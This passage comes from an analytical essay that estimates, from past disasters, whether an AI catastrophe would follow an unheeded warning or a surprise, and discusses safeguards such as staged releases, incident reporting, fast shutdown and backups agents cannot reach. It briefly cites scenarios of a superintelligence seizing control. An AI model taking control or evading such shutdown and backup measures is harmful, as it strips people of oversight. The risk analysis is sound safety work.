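A catastrophe that nobody predicted in any sense is much less likely, because people have published so many scenarios. Clarke and Eddy's 2017 book presented Yudkowsky's warning fairly well, according to Bayesian Investor. A more recent essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, lists thirteen ways that a superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical parallels. For the danger of a more capable party taking control, the parallels include Cortés's defeat of the Aztecs, the Stuxnet computer worm and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after its board dismissed him. The author chose these because they fit, so they can't tell us how often a more capable party takes over, though they do show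 how easily a lenient grader could find a match after the event.

### No fire alarm

Even a clear sign of danger might not lead people to act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no signal would make people agree it was time to act on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those seated with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. He concludes that people in a group hesitate more because they are afraid of looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it,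 so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expects only ambiguous signs before AGI, because people can dismiss each advance by saying the task was easier than it had seemed. Even people close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky writes that people learn only in hindsight which signs they should have noticed.

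His argument supports both sides of the question about classes. People who see smoke and stay in their seats have failed to heed a sign of danger. But if the signs really are ambiguous, a grader who didn't know the outcome would often not count them as explicit warnings. The argument is also mainly about when AGI will arrive, but a much less capable system could cause a catastrophe of the size considered here.

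So far, his prediction has held up fairly well. The incidents of summer 2026 led to pauses and calls for restraint, but to nothing like the common agreement that a fire alarm creates. Under the definitions AI Impacts collects, the incidents were only warning signs, because a "warning shot" has to be a global catastrophe.

One of the first commenters on the essay reasonably objected that people leave when they hear a fire alarm partly because they have practised doing so since childhood. If so, governments and companies could choose a somewhat arbitrary signal in advance and train themselves to respond to it.

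### From cases to counts

The arguments point in different directions, so the illustrative estimate below shows what the past cases would imply by themselves. It uses the eleven catastrophes already graded, plus the eruption of Pinatubo, the only clear example so far of people acting on a warning but not doing enough. It leaves out the 194 volcanic eruptions, because people have watched that hazard for centuries, and Chernov's 20 disasters, because they are evidence about failures of reporting, not warnings. It also leaves out the 737 MAX, which would add another case that became well known for its overruled warnings.

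One version of the reference class includes all twelve cases, and the other includes only the five in which a technology itself caused the harm: the Comet, Castle Bravo, the DC-10, the ozone hole and Challenger. Those five are more like AI, but they are a very small sample.

The loose test uses the high reading of each disputed case, and the strict test uses the low reading. The strict test no longer requires a warning to give a rough date, because only the Challenger warning did.

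Eight of the twelve cases were selected because they had a famous warning: September 11, Katrina, Fukushima, Challenger, the DC-10, the financial crisis, COVID-19 and Pinatubo. If a famous warning made a catastrophe three times as likely to be selected, each of these eight counts as one third of a case, and the other four count in full.

**Pseudo-counts.** With so few cases, a class could get a probability of zero just because the list happens to contain no example of it. A common remedy is to add a small imaginary count, a, to every class:

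P(class) = (n + a) / (N + 4a)

Here n is the weighted count for the class, N is the weighted total, and a is set at 0.5.

Under the loose test, ten of the twelve cases had an unheeded warning. Seven of them count as a third each and three count in full, which makes 5.33. The weighted total is 8/3 + 4, or 6.67. The probability of an unheeded warning is therefore

(5.33 + 0.5) / (6.67 + 2) = 67%

The same calculation gives the other figures:

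| Cases | Test | Unpredicted | Surprise in mechanism | Unheeded | Acted on, but not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | Loose | 6% | 17% | 67% | 10% |
| All twelve | Strict | 17% | 60% | 13% | 10% |
| Five technologies | Loose | 9% | 26% | 56% | 9% |
| Five technologies | Strict | 9% | 62% | 21% | 9% |

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters. The starting point is the 67% figure for an unheeded warning, which uses all twelve cases and the loose test.

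| Change | Share unheeded |
|---|---|
| Strict test | 13% |
| More convincing reading of each case | 52% |
| Five technologies only | 56% |
| No discount for selection | 75% |
| Famous warnings nine times as likely to be included | 62% |
| Pseudo-count of 2 for each class | 50% |

The choice of test affects the share far more than anything else. Switching from the loose test to the strict one lowers the share by 54 percentage points, while the largest statistical change, a bigger pseudo-count, lowers it by 17. Two people who agree on every fact of an AI catastrophe could therefore still disagree about whether anyone had predicted it.

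The 52% comes from using whichever reading of each case seems more convincing, and splitting September 11 and Katrina evenly between the two classes. It is probably the best single figure for past catastrophes. The rest of the distribution is 17% unpredicted, 21% surprise in mechanism, and 10% acted on but not enough.

For AI, 17% seems too high for a catastrophe that nobody predicted even in general terms. Most of it comes from Lake Nyos, where hardly anyone had thought about the hazard, whereas thousands of people are thinking about what AI might do. Cutting it to 5% and moving the difference to surprise in mechanism, since people understand AI systems poorly, gives this prior:

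| Class | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unheeded | 52% |
| Surprise in mechanism | 33% |
| Acted on, but not enough | 10% |
| Unpredicted | 5% |

The adjustment is a matter of judgement. Hindsight has probably inflated the count of unheeded warnings, so the 52% could well be too high. The 10% is the weakest figure because it is based on one case, Pinatubo. That figure should rise if companies and governments respond seriously to the warnings, since more of the catastrophes that still happen would then follow a real effort to prevent them.

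The prior rests on evidence equivalent to fewer than seven cases. It is reasonable to think, though without much confidence, that an unheeded warning is somewhat more likely than a surprise.

### What each class implies for preparation

If the main danger is that people won't act on a warning, the most useful step is to decide in advance what will count as a reason to stop. Barkett and colleagues propose that companies release a model in stages and require positive evidence of safety before moving to the next stage. This would prevent a reversal of the burden of proof like the one before the Challenger launch. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass the objections to someone outside the management chain responsible for the release.

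Appointing an official critic probably isn't enough. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had little effect because the rest of the group could tell the dissent wasn't sincere. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the decision.

A catastrophe that could happen in an unforeseen way calls for broad defences, such as the ability to shut systems down quickly and backups that agents cannot reach. Learning from small failures before they become large ones also helps. Barkett and colleagues suggest an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, like the one pilots use, and an independent investigator modelled on the NTSB that publishes its findings in full. They also recommend funding research into what happens inside AI models.

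Preparing for something nobody has predicted requires most of the same defences, plus people whose job is to look for new dangers. This class has a probability of about 5%, so it would not justify a very large search on its own.

If people act on a warning but do too little, the remedy is to leave a wide margin for error and test the precautions under realistic conditions, as OpenAI did only after the Hugging Face breach. A first catastrophe should also make people better prepared for the next one, but it may not. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research even though a laboratory leak may have caused COVID-19.

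The prior can also help in choosing between these measures. Suppose that one programme would prevent half of the catastrophes that follow an unheeded warning and none of the others, and that a second programme, at the same cost, would prevent a fifth of all catastrophes. The first programme is better only if the unheeded share exceeds 40%. It would prevent about 34% of all catastrophes if the share were 67%, but only about 7% if it were 13%. At 52%, it would prevent 26%, compared with 20% for the second programme, but a fairly small change in how strictly someone grades the past cases would reverse the choice.
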